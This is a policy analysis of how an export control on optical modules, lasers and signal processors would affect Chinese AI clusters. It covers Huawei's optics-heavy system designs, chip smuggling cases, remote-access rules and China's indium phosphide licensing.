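Suppose a network connects 16,384 accelerators, each with one 800 Gb/s port, through three layers of 64-port switches at full bandwidth. The network has six link ends per accelerator. If every link is optical and each module holds one port, it needs 98,304 modules.

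NVIDIA's example site has the same ratio. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Weaves Silicon Photonics Into InfiniBand And Ethernet* gives 2.4 million modules of about 17 watts each for 400,000 GPUs, or six per GPU. The earlier estimate of 1.7 to 3.3 modules per accelerator at this site was too low because it assumed 30 watts per module.

The buyer now replaces each module with two at 400 Gb/s, which adds 98,304 modules and the same number of ports. The effect on switches depends on their front panels. A switch chip that runs 64 ports at 800 Gb/s can usually run 128 at 400 Gb/s, but the front panel then needs 128 sockets.

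| | 800 Gb/s modules | 400 Gb/s modules, 64-socket switches | 400 Gb/s modules, 128-socket switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | 98,304 | 196,608 | 196,608 |
| Switches | 1,280 | 2,560 | 1,280 |
| Extra power | – | Up to 3.4 megawatts | Up to 0.8 megawatts |

The power figures are rough and based on an assumed draw of 17 to 25 watts for two older modules together. Lambda gives 7 kilowatts for a standard switch. If that includes modules for 144 ports, a 64-port switch without its modules would draw about 2 kilowatts.

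At 2,200 watts per accelerator, the cluster draws about 36 megawatts. The swap would add almost 10% to that with the wrong switches and at most about 2% with the right ones. Even if each 400 Gb/s module cost as much as the one it replaced, at an average price of $450, the extra modules would cost $44 million, or $2,700 per accelerator. Technicians would also have about twice as many failed modules to replace.

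In a smaller cluster, 128-port switches can connect 8,192 accelerators in two layers instead of three. The buyer then needs a third more modules but 40% fewer switches.

### Wiring more of the cluster with copper

A different layout could avoid most of the optics. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a Huawei design that connects neighbouring accelerators directly instead of sending everything through central switches. Each accelerator links to every other accelerator on its board. Boards connect to the other boards in the rack, racks connect to nearby racks, and so on up to about 8,000 accelerators.

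In this design, 87% of the cables are passive copper and about 1 metre long, 7% are active and about 10 metres long, and 6% are optical. Compared with a full-bandwidth switched network, it uses 93% fewer optical modules and trains at most 7% more slowly. In the 16,384-accelerator example, a 93% cut would leave about 6,900 modules.

The result depends on which accelerators need to exchange data. In the Huawei model that Liao and colleagues analysed, 97% of traffic came from tensor parallelism and from splitting long texts across accelerators, and only 1.5% was expert traffic. Developers can keep the first two kinds between nearby accelerators. DeepSeek-V3 sent much more of its traffic to experts on other servers, so it might lose more than 7% on such a network. The 10-metre cables could also be hard to replace at the highest speeds without foreign signal processors.

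This result is uncomfortable for a government considering a control because it comes from Huawei, the company the control would most likely target. Huawei has so far sold systems that use a lot of optics. It could use less if optics became scarce, but it would have to redesign boards, racks and software.

### Inside CloudMatrix 384

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 16-rack system in which 12 racks hold the 384 Ascend 910C accelerators and four hold only switches.

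Each of its 48 servers has eight accelerators, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. Each of the seven switch chips connects to a different group of 16 switch chips in the switch racks. That makes 48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376 links, enough to carry everything the servers can send at once. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% below bandwidth inside a server, and the extra delay is under a microsecond. A developer can therefore spread tensor or expert parallelism over hundreds of accelerators instead of eight.

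*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) counts 6,912 modules of 400 Gb/s, none with a signal processor. It attributes 14 modules per accelerator to the scale-up network, or 5,376 in total, which leaves four for the scale-out network. The scale-up count equals the number of links even though each link has two ends, probably because each module serves two links. Huawei's bandwidth figures imply roughly 230 Gb/s per link, so a 400 Gb/s module could carry two if it ran slightly above its nominal speed.

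Nvidia considered a similar optical scale-up network for 256 GPUs in 2022. Patel and colleagues explain that it dropped the plan because the modules made the network too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei had more reason to accept those drawbacks because it could not get better chips.

### What the extra optics buys

Each Ascend 910C has about a third of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. CloudMatrix makes up for this by using five times as many chips as Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. It reaches 300 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with the rack's 180, and has 3.6 times as much memory.

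Huawei's CloudMatrix cluster uses 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200, or about 2.5 times as much for the same computation. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts the second figure at 2.3.

Most of this difference comes from the chips. If Nvidia's rack draws 120 kilowatts, CloudMatrix draws about 490. Its 6,912 optical modules would use 55 kilowatts at 8 watts each, which is probably an overestimate for modules without signal processors. Without those 55 kilowatts, CloudMatrix would still use about 2.2 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's rack.

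China can supply the electricity for this more easily than the United States could. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of advanced silicon but not of electricity, having added as much generating capacity since about 2011 as the entire US grid has. Chip supply is the main limit. If Huawei could make only 200,000 chips in 2025, as the head of BIS estimated, they would fill about 520 CloudMatrix systems, with the combined computing power of about 62,000 Blackwell GPUs.

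### The larger Atlas systems

Huawei's later systems are bigger, but not as big as it first announced. The table compares the plans in Xu's 2025 speech with what Huawei was offering a year later.

| System | Announced in September 2025 | Offered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 | 8,192 accelerators in 160 cabinets, fourth quarter of 2026 | Up to 1,024 accelerators |
| Atlas 960 | 15,488 accelerators in 220 cabinets, fourth quarter of 2027 | 4,096 accelerators in the 960E version, with the first chips due in early 2027 |

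Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* gives the details of the smaller Atlas 950. The chips also have less memory than Xu promised (96 gigabytes instead of 144) and slightly slower links. Huawei has not explained the changes. A shortage of chips or memory seems at least as likely a cause as a shortage of optics. Huawei may yet sell larger versions.

Each Atlas 950 accelerator has almost the same link bandwidth as a Blackwell GPU (1,680 GB/s compared with 1,800, counting both directions) but less than a fifth of its speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Huawei therefore provides about five times as much bandwidth per unit of computing as Nvidia. A 64-accelerator cabinet draws about 100 kilowatts and still uses roughly five times as much power per 8-bit operation as Nvidia's 2024 rack.

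The Atlas 960E uses near-packaged optics instead of plug-in modules. According to newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), a copy of Huawei's press release, 5,500 optical engines replace 48,000 modules of 800 Gb/s each and save over 550 kilowatts. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives 40,000 modules instead. Huawei's number fits better, because 5,500 engines at 7,200 Gb/s have the same total bandwidth as 49,500 such modules.

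Each engine has 36 channels of 200 Gb/s and, unusually, a built-in laser. Huawei says the engine is mass-produced. A week before the launch, however, TechNode's *Huawei showcases a 7.2Tbps near-package optics module for AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that it was still in development and that volume production would depend on suppliers and manufacturing. Huawei has not said who makes the lasers. If they are Chinese, China is further ahead in making such lasers than its laser makers' sales suggest.

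### Why optics matters more to Chinese clusters

Huawei's CloudMatrix uses 18 optical modules per accelerator, not counting the switches that would join several systems. Lambda gives a figure of 655,000 modules for a data centre with 128,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about five each. Huawei needs around 11 times as many modules as Nvidia for the same amount of computing, though each probably carries half as much data.

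An effective denial of optics would therefore remove the main way in which Huawei compensates for weaker chips.

But a foreign government cannot easily deny China the finished modules, because China assembles its own. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C systems. If all of them are full-size, they contain about 7 million modules, equal to a sixth of the number of fast modules the world bought in 2025.

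Counterpoint Research estimates that over 90% of the leading Chinese makers' revenue from 800 and 1,600 Gb/s modules comes from abroad. Chinese clusters would therefore need only a small part of the lasers and signal processors that these companies now buy. Domestic suppliers could meet that need even if they fell far short of replacing all the imported components.

### Chinese lasers

Chinese companies can make continuous-wave lasers in volume but still have trouble with the fastest EMLs. TMTPost's October 2026 investor commentary, *FCC阴影下，中国光芯片的生死竞速*, describes the state of Chinese production for both types. Its account of American regulation is confused, so its policy judgements deserve little weight, but its technical details are specific and fit other evidence.

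Current 800 and 1,600 Gb/s silicon photonics modules use lasers of 70 or 100 milliwatts, and Chinese companies produce both in large quantities. Yuanjie is the leading example, and is probably the laser-chip maker that reported capacity for 10 million of these lasers in its listing document. Supplies of the 100-milliwatt version may stay tight until 2027. Lasers above 150 milliwatts, for co-packaged and near-packaged optics, have much lower yields and few qualified makers.

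With ten million lasers, one Chinese company could in principle supply Huawei's estimated 2025 production of 200,000 Ascend accelerators. At 18 modules each, the accelerators need 3.6 million modules, which would take 7.2 million lasers if each 400 Gb/s module used two.

Source Photonics, owned by the Chinese company Dongshan Precision, produces 100 Gb/s EML chips at scale and has sent samples of 200 Gb/s ones. Everbright Photonics has also reported volume production of 100 Gb/s EMLs. According to TMTPost, yields at 100 Gb/s are 75 to 85% for foreign makers and about half that for Chinese makers. Low yields waste indium phosphide wafers, which are already scarce.

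Most of the important machines are still imported, including crystal-growth reactors and the electron-beam tools that draw the finest features. A few foreign companies dominate the market for electron-beam tools.

### Silicon photonics and signal processors

China has had its own silicon photonics process since 2020, when CUMEC, a state-backed research centre in Chongqing, released one at 180 nanometres. To switch to a Chinese process, module makers that now use foreign factories such as Tower's would have to redesign each chip, test it and raise its yield, which could take one to two years.

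Signal processors are the largest gap. According to TMTPost, Chinese companies cannot make competitive ones and have mostly given up trying. The foreign leaders keep moving to better manufacturing processes. Marvell has sold processors for 1,600 Gb/s modules made on a 5-nanometre process since 2023 and on a 3-nanometre process since 2024 (Marvell, 2026). *Broadcom’s DSP Launch Intensifies the AI Optics Race with Marvell* (Burke, 2026) describes a new 3-nanometre design from Broadcom.

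SMIC's 7-nanometre process could be good enough for an older generation of signal processors. Inphi, which Marvell later bought, introduced a 7-nanometre processor for 800 Gb/s modules in 2020. But someone in China would first have to design a good signal processor, and its production would compete with Huawei's accelerators for SMIC's limited capacity.

Huawei has less need to try, since CloudMatrix works without them. Huawei designs its own accelerators and switch chips, and both already contain circuits that correct distorted signals. Chinese cloud companies that use Nvidia accelerators and other companies' switches would find the change harder because they have less control over the chips at each end.

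### Could photonics get China around the chip controls?

Some Chinese commentators have hoped that photonics would do much more than improve links. CSIS's *Controlling Light* quotes Chen Wenling, an economist at a government-backed think tank, who said in March 2023 that photonic chips could let China "change lanes and overtake". Chen predicted that they would carry more than 1,000 times as much information as silicon chips. Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University, argued that photonic chips would eventually make electronic chips obsolete.

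These predictions are about computing with light, which is a different technology from linking electronic chips with light. Photonic processors are attractive because they can use old manufacturing processes. Researchers at Tsinghua University reported that one with 180-nanometre electronics ran certain image-recognition tasks 3,000 times faster than a leading GPU.

CSIS doubted that such processors would replace electronic ones soon, because they handle only a narrow range of calculations and lack software. Three years later, Huawei still builds its largest AI systems from electronic accelerators, and the production line that Chen expected in 2023 has not changed that.

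The more modest hope is that optical links could make up for weaker chips. *中國光學晶片又一突破！新光互連系統助 AI 推論速度增 100 倍、算力僅需 1/9* (TechNews, July 2026) reported that a Peking University team had linked standard electronic chips with an all-optical network. The system reportedly sped up AI inference across several chips more than 100-fold with a ninth of the computing resources.

A simple limit shows why this result cannot apply to clusters in general. If better links are the only change, then:

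largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time spent waiting for data)

A 100-fold gain is possible only if the original system spent at least 99% of its time waiting. When DeepSeek trained V3, communication between servers took about as long as computation. Perfect links could at most have doubled the training speed, and DeepSeek had already achieved most of that gain by communicating and computing at the same time. The Peking University system also relied on particular algorithms, which may account for part of the improvement.

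CloudMatrix better supports the modest version of the claim. Optics lets Huawei combine five weak chips to outperform one strong chip, but Huawei still has to obtain the five chips. Patel and colleagues say that most of the 910C's silicon came from TSMC, in breach of US sanctions, and that its memory came from Samsung. Xu also acknowledged that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing "for a relatively long time".

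### How long a denial would bind

The estimates below give the time until Chinese buyers could get enough of a part, or work around it at moderate cost. They assume that the control takes effect suddenly, that Japan supports it, and that Chinese buyers have no large stockpiles.

| Part denied | Chinese supply in late 2026 | Workaround | Time the denial would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous-wave lasers up to 100 milliwatts | Mass production | Hardly needed | Months |
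| EMLs at 100 Gb/s | Volume production with low yields | Silicon photonics | About a year |
| EMLs at 200 Gb/s | Samples | Silicon photonics, or more modules at lower speed | Two to four years for the part; one to two for most clusters |
| Continuous-wave lasers above 150 milliwatts | Few qualified makers | More lasers of lower power | Two to three years |
| Signal processors for 400 and 800 Gb/s modules | No competitive maker | Modules without them | Little effect on Huawei; one to two years for others |
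| Signal processors for 1,600 Gb/s modules | None | Near-packaged optics, or slower modules | Five years or more for the part; two to three for most clusters |

The laser estimates start from TMTPost's figures of two to three years to build a new indium phosphide production line and about two years for large customers to approve a new supplier. Chinese makers have already done part of this work, and Chinese buyers with no alternative would approve parts faster than American cloud companies do. The signal-processor estimates are less certain, because nobody outside Huawei knows how far its own designs have progressed.

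During these periods, a denial would mostly raise costs. A developer who had to use 400 Gb/s modules would need up to about a tenth more power, roughly the penalty in the two-for-one example. Nvidia's H200, which the United States may now license for sale to China, normally uses 400 Gb/s ports anyway. The denial would matter more if Chinese developers obtained many accelerators designed for 1,600 Gb/s links.

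Governments could keep the laser controls effective for longer by also restricting crystal-growth reactors and electron-beam tools. Chinese companies could still raise output without new production lines, because bringing their 100 Gb/s EML yields up to foreign levels would roughly double the number of usable lasers from each wafer.

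## Smuggling, relabelling and clusters abroad

The estimates of how long a denial would constrain Chinese developers assume that restricted parts stay out of China and that those developers train their models there. Neither assumption has held reliably for AI chips. Most Chinese buyers can import optical modules legally, so the modules have no comparable history and the chip cases are the best available guide.

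### How many AI chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the middle estimate, smuggled chips would provide roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the quantity each seems to handle, which gave about 700,000. These sellers advertise because Chinese law does not forbid the trade, so reporters can count them.

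Two cases account for almost 90% of the chips in Epoch AI's list of allegations. One involves servers made by the Californian company Super Micro, and the other involves the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. If none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, the total on the list would fall by about 40%. Epoch AI also had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered. Its middle guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

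CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000. Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its count of sellers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of two independent estimates.

### The prosecutions and the routes

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, including a co-founder. The indictment, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. According to the indictment, many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to this company, which worked with a logistics firm to repack them in unmarked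 boxes and send them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks in spring 2025.

One of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

The table adds cases from three other Justice Department announcements: *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* and *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Most of the details are allegations that no court has yet tested.

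| Goods | Method and route | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|
| 400 A100 chips, plus two shipments that investigators stopped | A Florida "realtor" that never dealt in property; Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | False shipping papers; new labels with an invented brand name on some chips | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two others charged, December 2025 |
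| More than $300 million of servers | False paperwork; shipments through third countries | Owner of a Californian company arrested, October 2026 |

The same countries appear in other evidence. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or about 0.5% of the value of the Super Micro purchases. Trade records appear to reveal only a small part of the smuggling, perhaps because smugglers describe the goods as something else.

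### Renting computing power outside China

A Chinese developer does not need to smuggle chips if it can use them over the internet. Tang and Tran call remote access "a path of least resistance" and note reports that buyers linked to China hide their identity behind intermediaries. Epoch AI's estimate, published in April 2026, excludes this computing. At that time, renting chips abroad was generally legal if neither the customer nor the purpose was on a restricted list.

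In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will give a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China or owned by a parent there. Unless the buyer is American, it also requires a licence for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion.

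Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined performance score of 12 million. At 15,832 per chip, that is about 760 H100s, half the number that counts as a supercomputer under the older rule. The threshold also applies to "linked" data centres that share resources and work as one, whereas the older rule does not count distant sites. Data centres that already serve customers covered by the new rule have 90 days to get a licence.

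Customers could still split their work among clusters, and low-communication training makes this more practical. Tang and Tran report experts' view that if a developer can divide a job among about ten clusters, regulators may have to set thresholds ten times lower, which would expose many ordinary cloud users to monitoring. The new rule's definition of linked sites might not cover separate rentals from unrelated companies. The licence requirement also depends on what the exporter or operator knows.

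Rented clusters are a more basic problem for a control on optics than smuggling is. A cluster in Malaysia receives its transceivers there, so a ban on shipping them to China would not affect a Chinese company that rents the cluster. The November rule covers the chips in such a cluster but not ordinary optical modules.

BIS could extend it to modules or their parts. But requiring licences for lasers and signal processors shipped to Thailand would slow American supply unless BIS exempted manufacturers there, such as Nvidia's supplier Fabrinet.

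### How modules differ from chips

Modules are cheaper, smaller and more numerous than accelerators, and many more kinds of company make and buy them.

| | AI accelerators | Optical modules of 400 Gb/s or faster |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025, built up over several years | More than 42 million shipped in 2025 alone |
| Price | About $31,000, including a share of the server | About $450 |
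| Size | Eight fill a server weighing around 100 kilograms | About as big as a finger |
| Makers | A few, with Nvidia far ahead | Dozens; the top two have just under half of revenue |
| Ordinary buyers | Mainly cloud and AI companies | Also telephone companies and other businesses |
| Supply inside China | Short | Large surplus for export |

The stockpile figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the total. That figure measures computing power rather than physical chips, so the comparison with modules is rough. A single year's sales would be smaller than the stockpile. The chip price is the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case divided by the roughly 80,000 chips that Epoch AI attributes to that case.

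An order for modules would also attract less attention than an order for chips. Epoch AI cites a broker's account of a $120 million order for 2,400 chips that was large enough to trigger a visit by Nvidia staff. At 3.5 modules per accelerator, a cluster of that size needs 8,400 modules, which would cost less than $4 million. In 2025, the world's factories made that many fast modules in about two hours.

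The optical modules would also be easy to transport. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs 350,000 of them, which take up about 10 cubic metres. Even if packaging made that volume five times larger, they would fit in one large shipping container. By comparison, the cluster's servers, about 12,500 of them, would weigh more than 1,000 tonnes.

AI chips and optical modules are both commonly resold, but there are more legitimate reasons to resell modules. Specialist sellers programme modules to work in several manufacturers' switches, and data centres sell used ones when they upgrade. The size of this trade is unclear. An unknown reseller with thousands of transceivers is therefore less suspicious than one with thousands of H100s, and is probably legitimate.

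The largest difference is that optical modules may not need to be smuggled. A restricted accelerator has to cross a border illegally, but Chinese module makers already import foreign lasers and signal processors legally and could send some of the finished modules to a different customer. If the United States cut these companies off completely, smugglers would probably carry signal processors, which are smaller than modules, and leave the assembly to Chinese factories.

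### Why a missing module reveals less

According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The count was informative to investigators because each missing GPU represents a known amount of computing power, and very few buyers would have an innocent explanation for 50,000 missing GPUs.

A similar gap in a record of modules would be much harder to interpret, because modules fail and technicians throw them away. At the failure rate that Meta measured for plug-in modules, about 670,000 of those sold in 2025 would fail in a year of continuous use, almost twice as many as a cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs. Operators also keep spares, and few have a reason to track them as carefully as $31,000 chips.

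Even an accurate count would be a poor guide to the size of a hidden cluster, because networks use very different numbers of modules. Meta's Llama 3 cluster uses about 1.1 per accelerator, while Huawei's CloudMatrix uses 18. At those ratios, a loss of 350,000 modules could mean between about 19,000 and 320,000 accelerators. It could also mean none, since modules do no computing and a buyer without accelerators has little use for them.

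A missing module might not indicate a violation. An American-made transceiver that disappears from a warehouse in Malaysia could be in China, alongside millions of similar Chinese products, or in a telephone exchange in Jakarta. Investigators could learn more from missing signal processors for 1,600 Gb/s modules, because China has no competitive maker of these chips and telephone companies have little use for such fast parts.

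### Which country a module belongs to

The November rule on remote access is based on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered, older export rules mainly on where goods are going, and customs duties largely on where goods come from. For optical modules, these criteria can lead to opposite results.

Cignal AI illustrates this with TeraHop, a brand that the Chinese company Innolight uses outside China. A TeraHop module could contain a signal processor from Marvell and optics from Lumentum, both American companies, and be assembled in Malaysia. Cignal AI asks whether such a module is Chinese, and what would happen if Cisco put its own label on a module made by Innolight.

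| What the rule looks at | Result for the TeraHop module | How the rule could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Country of assembly | Malaysian | The maker moves its final assembly |
| Maker's parent company | Chinese | New brands, relabelling, changes of ownership |
| Origin of the parts | US export law probably covers the main chips | The maker switches to Chinese parts or leaves out the signal processor |
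| Customer's parent company | Depends on who buys it | Front companies, intermediaries and rented clusters |

Cignal AI says companies could easily get around a rule based on country of origin, whereas a rule that names a company applies wherever that company builds. Cignal AI was discussing imports into the United States, but the same is true of exports. A ban on sending signal processors to China would still let Innolight assemble modules in Thailand and ship them to China. To prevent this, BIS would have to name Innolight or make every buyer of the signal processors promise not to pass them on in any form.

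Company-based rules work only if officials know who owns each company. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (November 2026) reported that both companies have Chinese owners. Although Nvidia's chips have few large buyers, journalists found these two before the government took any public action. Optical modules have far more buyers, and hardly anyone has had a reason to investigate them.

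A control on China also has to identify the final customer, which matters more than the nationality of the module. A TeraHop module bought by Google poses no problem for American policy. But a Singaporean company could buy the same module for a data centre in Malaysia and rent the cluster to a Chinese developer. The maker's parent, the place of assembly and the buyer's address would not show that the user is Chinese. Of the rules in the table, only one based on the customer could cover this case, and it would have to apply to the tenant as well as the buyer.

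### Serial numbers

Governments could require makers to register the serial number of every module they sell. This would cost little, because modules already carry serial numbers on a label and in a small internal memory that the switch can read. An operator whose software reports serial numbers accurately could list all its modules in minutes.

Labels offer little protection against a determined smuggler. The Super Micro indictment describes two people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto "dummy" servers to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection. The dummies were non-working copies that stood in for machines already sent to China. Electronic records are harder to change than stickers, but sellers already rewrite some of a module's identifying data to make it compatible with different switches. A secure record would need a secret key inside the module's signal processor,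 which a rule could require only for future products.

Serial numbers would help most where the operator has agreed to inspection, but they would do little in a Chinese cluster that American officials cannot enter.

### Reports from makers

A sales register could start with signal processors. Broadcom and Marvell would report how many they sold and to whom, and module makers would report where the finished products went. The accounts would have to balance to within a few percent to reveal a diversion large enough for a big cluster.

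The chip cases suggest caution about relying on sellers. Dent's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (2026) reported that US officials had found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the government's inquiry into Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Prosecutors allege that a senior executive and co-founder of Super Micro deceived the company's compliance team.

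Companies that do business in the United States have a lot to lose. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in BIS penalties and forfeitures in a year over semiconductor technology sent to China, including $252 million from Applied Materials for shipping $126 million of chip-making equipment through a Korean subsidiary. A fine of twice the value of the goods would probably make Marvell and Broadcom careful, but it would matter much less to a small reseller that can close and reopen under another name.

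C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) recommends stronger checks by resellers and distributors as well as by chip makers. For modules, that would mean many more companies doing paperwork on much smaller sales.

### End-use checks

Officials and sellers can also visit customers to check that the goods are where they should be. Super Micro carried out such an audit in August 2025, and the Commerce Department later arranged its own inspection. According to the indictment, the smugglers staged dummy servers for both.

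Checks can take a long time to lead to action, even when officials are already suspicious. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the US investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024 and that officials visited the company in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), but the Commerce Department did not put the company on its trade blacklist until November 2026. Megaspeed says it cooperated with inspectors and takes export law seriously, and it has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

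Counting every module would take more work and yield less information. At one minute each, checking 350,000 modules by hand would take one person about three years of working time. Inspectors could instead check a random sample, or use the switches' own records if they trusted the switches. Tang and Tran consider it structurally very difficult to verify how buyers inside China use even accelerators, since companies can move them after import and hide the real user behind a shell company.

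Cloud companies' records may be more useful for clusters abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that providers already record how they connect their GPUs and how much network bandwidth customers use. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters that had links above 100 Gb/s and were capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Providers' records show that a large connected cluster exists without anyone counting its transceivers, but they depend on the provider's honesty and leave out companies that own their machines.

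### Firmware locks

A firmware lock would stop a module from working unless it received permission, such as a coded licence tied to one customer. Switch makers already use a mild form of this. Their switches reject or warn about modules that do not identify themselves as an approved brand. The market in compatible modules exists largely because other sellers learned to pass these checks.

A lock that used proper cryptography would be harder to defeat, but it would need a way to receive its licence. Cignal AI points out that operators manage a transceiver through the equipment it plugs into. In a Chinese cluster, that equipment would often be a Chinese switch controlled by the company the lock was meant to stop. Chinese module makers could also choose parts without locks, or use designs that need no signal processor.

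The burden would fall mainly on legitimate users. A faulty licence or an expired key could disconnect thousands of accelerators in an American data centre, and buyers everywhere would have a new reason to prefer parts from other suppliers. Nobody appears to have published a working version for optical modules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop a comparable mechanism, which would count an accelerator's operations, and that it would then take four more years to reach enough machines.

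Location verification is further along for accelerators. Tang and Tran report that Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country some of its chips are in, though apparently only for the Blackwell generation so far. Early methods are accurate to within a few hundred miles, so officials might confuse a cluster in northern Vietnam with one in southern China, but they could tell either from one in Malaysia.

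## China's hold on the same supply chain

A US control on optical parts for Chinese clusters is still hypothetical, but since February 2025 China has required its exporters to get a licence to sell indium phosphide, an optical material, abroad. The effects show in the accounts of AXT, the American company that grows indium phosphide crystals in Beijing. The United States, meanwhile, has been drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese optical modules.

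### How the licensing works

China's Ministry of Commerce added indium phosphide to its list of dual-use (civilian and military) goods on 4 February 2025, the day a new US tariff on Chinese goods took effect. From that day, exporters needed a licence to ship it to any destination. The same rule covers trimethylindium and triethylindium, two compounds that factories use to grow crystal layers on wafers. Exporters have to identify the final user and the purpose, and the ministry has 45 working days to decide on an application. Sales within China need no licence.

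The ministry can tighten this control without changing the rule by approving fewer applications or taking longer to process them. The Next Web's *China tightens indium phosphide checks as AI demand climbs* argues that withholding a permit works as well as a ban and is harder to challenge.

### What AXT's accounts show

China granted AXT its first permits in late June 2025, almost five months after the rule took effect, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*. AXT reports its revenue but not how many wafers China has cleared, so the figures below measure quantity only indirectly.

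| Quarter | Indium phosphide revenue | Total revenue | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $3.6 million | $18.0 million | No permits until late June |
| Q3 2025 | $13.1 million | $28.0 million | Permits for several large orders |
| Q4 2025 | – | $23.0 million | Fewer permits than AXT expected |
| Q1 2026 | $13.6 million | $26.9 million | Slightly more permits than AXT expected |
| Q2 2026 | $30.7 million | $47.6 million | China provides over half of total revenue |
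| Q3 2026 | $54.3 million | $73.4 million | AXT rations all its customers |

AXT's indium phosphide revenue rose 3.6-fold between the second and third quarters of 2025, which is the clearest sign of licensing's effect. AXT (2025) attributed the increase to the permits it obtained, and demand is unlikely to have grown that much in three months. If the same sales had been spread evenly, AXT would have earned about $8.4 million in each quarter. On that assumption, the missing permits cut second-quarter sales by more than half, though AXT recovered most of the money in the next quarter.

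The fourth quarter gives a second estimate. AXT had forecast revenue of $27 to 30 million but brought in $23 million, mainly because China issued fewer export permits than expected, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits* (2026). The shortfall was 15 to 23%. AXT's revenue for all of 2025 fell by 11%, while the market for data-centre optics was growing rapidly.

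American buyers seem to have received the least. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 17% in Q1 after greater-than-expected export permits* (2026) reports that North America's share of AXT's revenue fell from 6% to 1% in the year to early 2026, while Europe's rose from 11% to 21%. In dollars, North American sales fell from about $1.2 million to $0.3 million, and European sales rose from about $2.1 million to $5.6 million. These figures cover all of AXT's materials. They may also overstate the effect on American companies, because Coherent has a laser factory in Sweden and Lumentum has one in Britain.

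### Separating licensing from demand

By late 2026, licensing was no longer the main cause of the shortage. AXT's customers inside China need no permit, yet Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3* reports that AXT was rationing supply to them too. AXT says it can't add capacity as fast as demand is growing, although it more than doubled its indium phosphide capacity in 2026 and plans to double it again in 2027.

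Licensing still affects who gets the scarce wafers. AXT can ship to a Chinese laser maker immediately, while a foreign one has to wait for a permit. AXT's revenue from Chinese laser makers more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026, and one of its executives expects roughly 60% of future revenue to come from inside China. China's investment in optics would have raised its share anyway, so licensing can't account for the whole shift.

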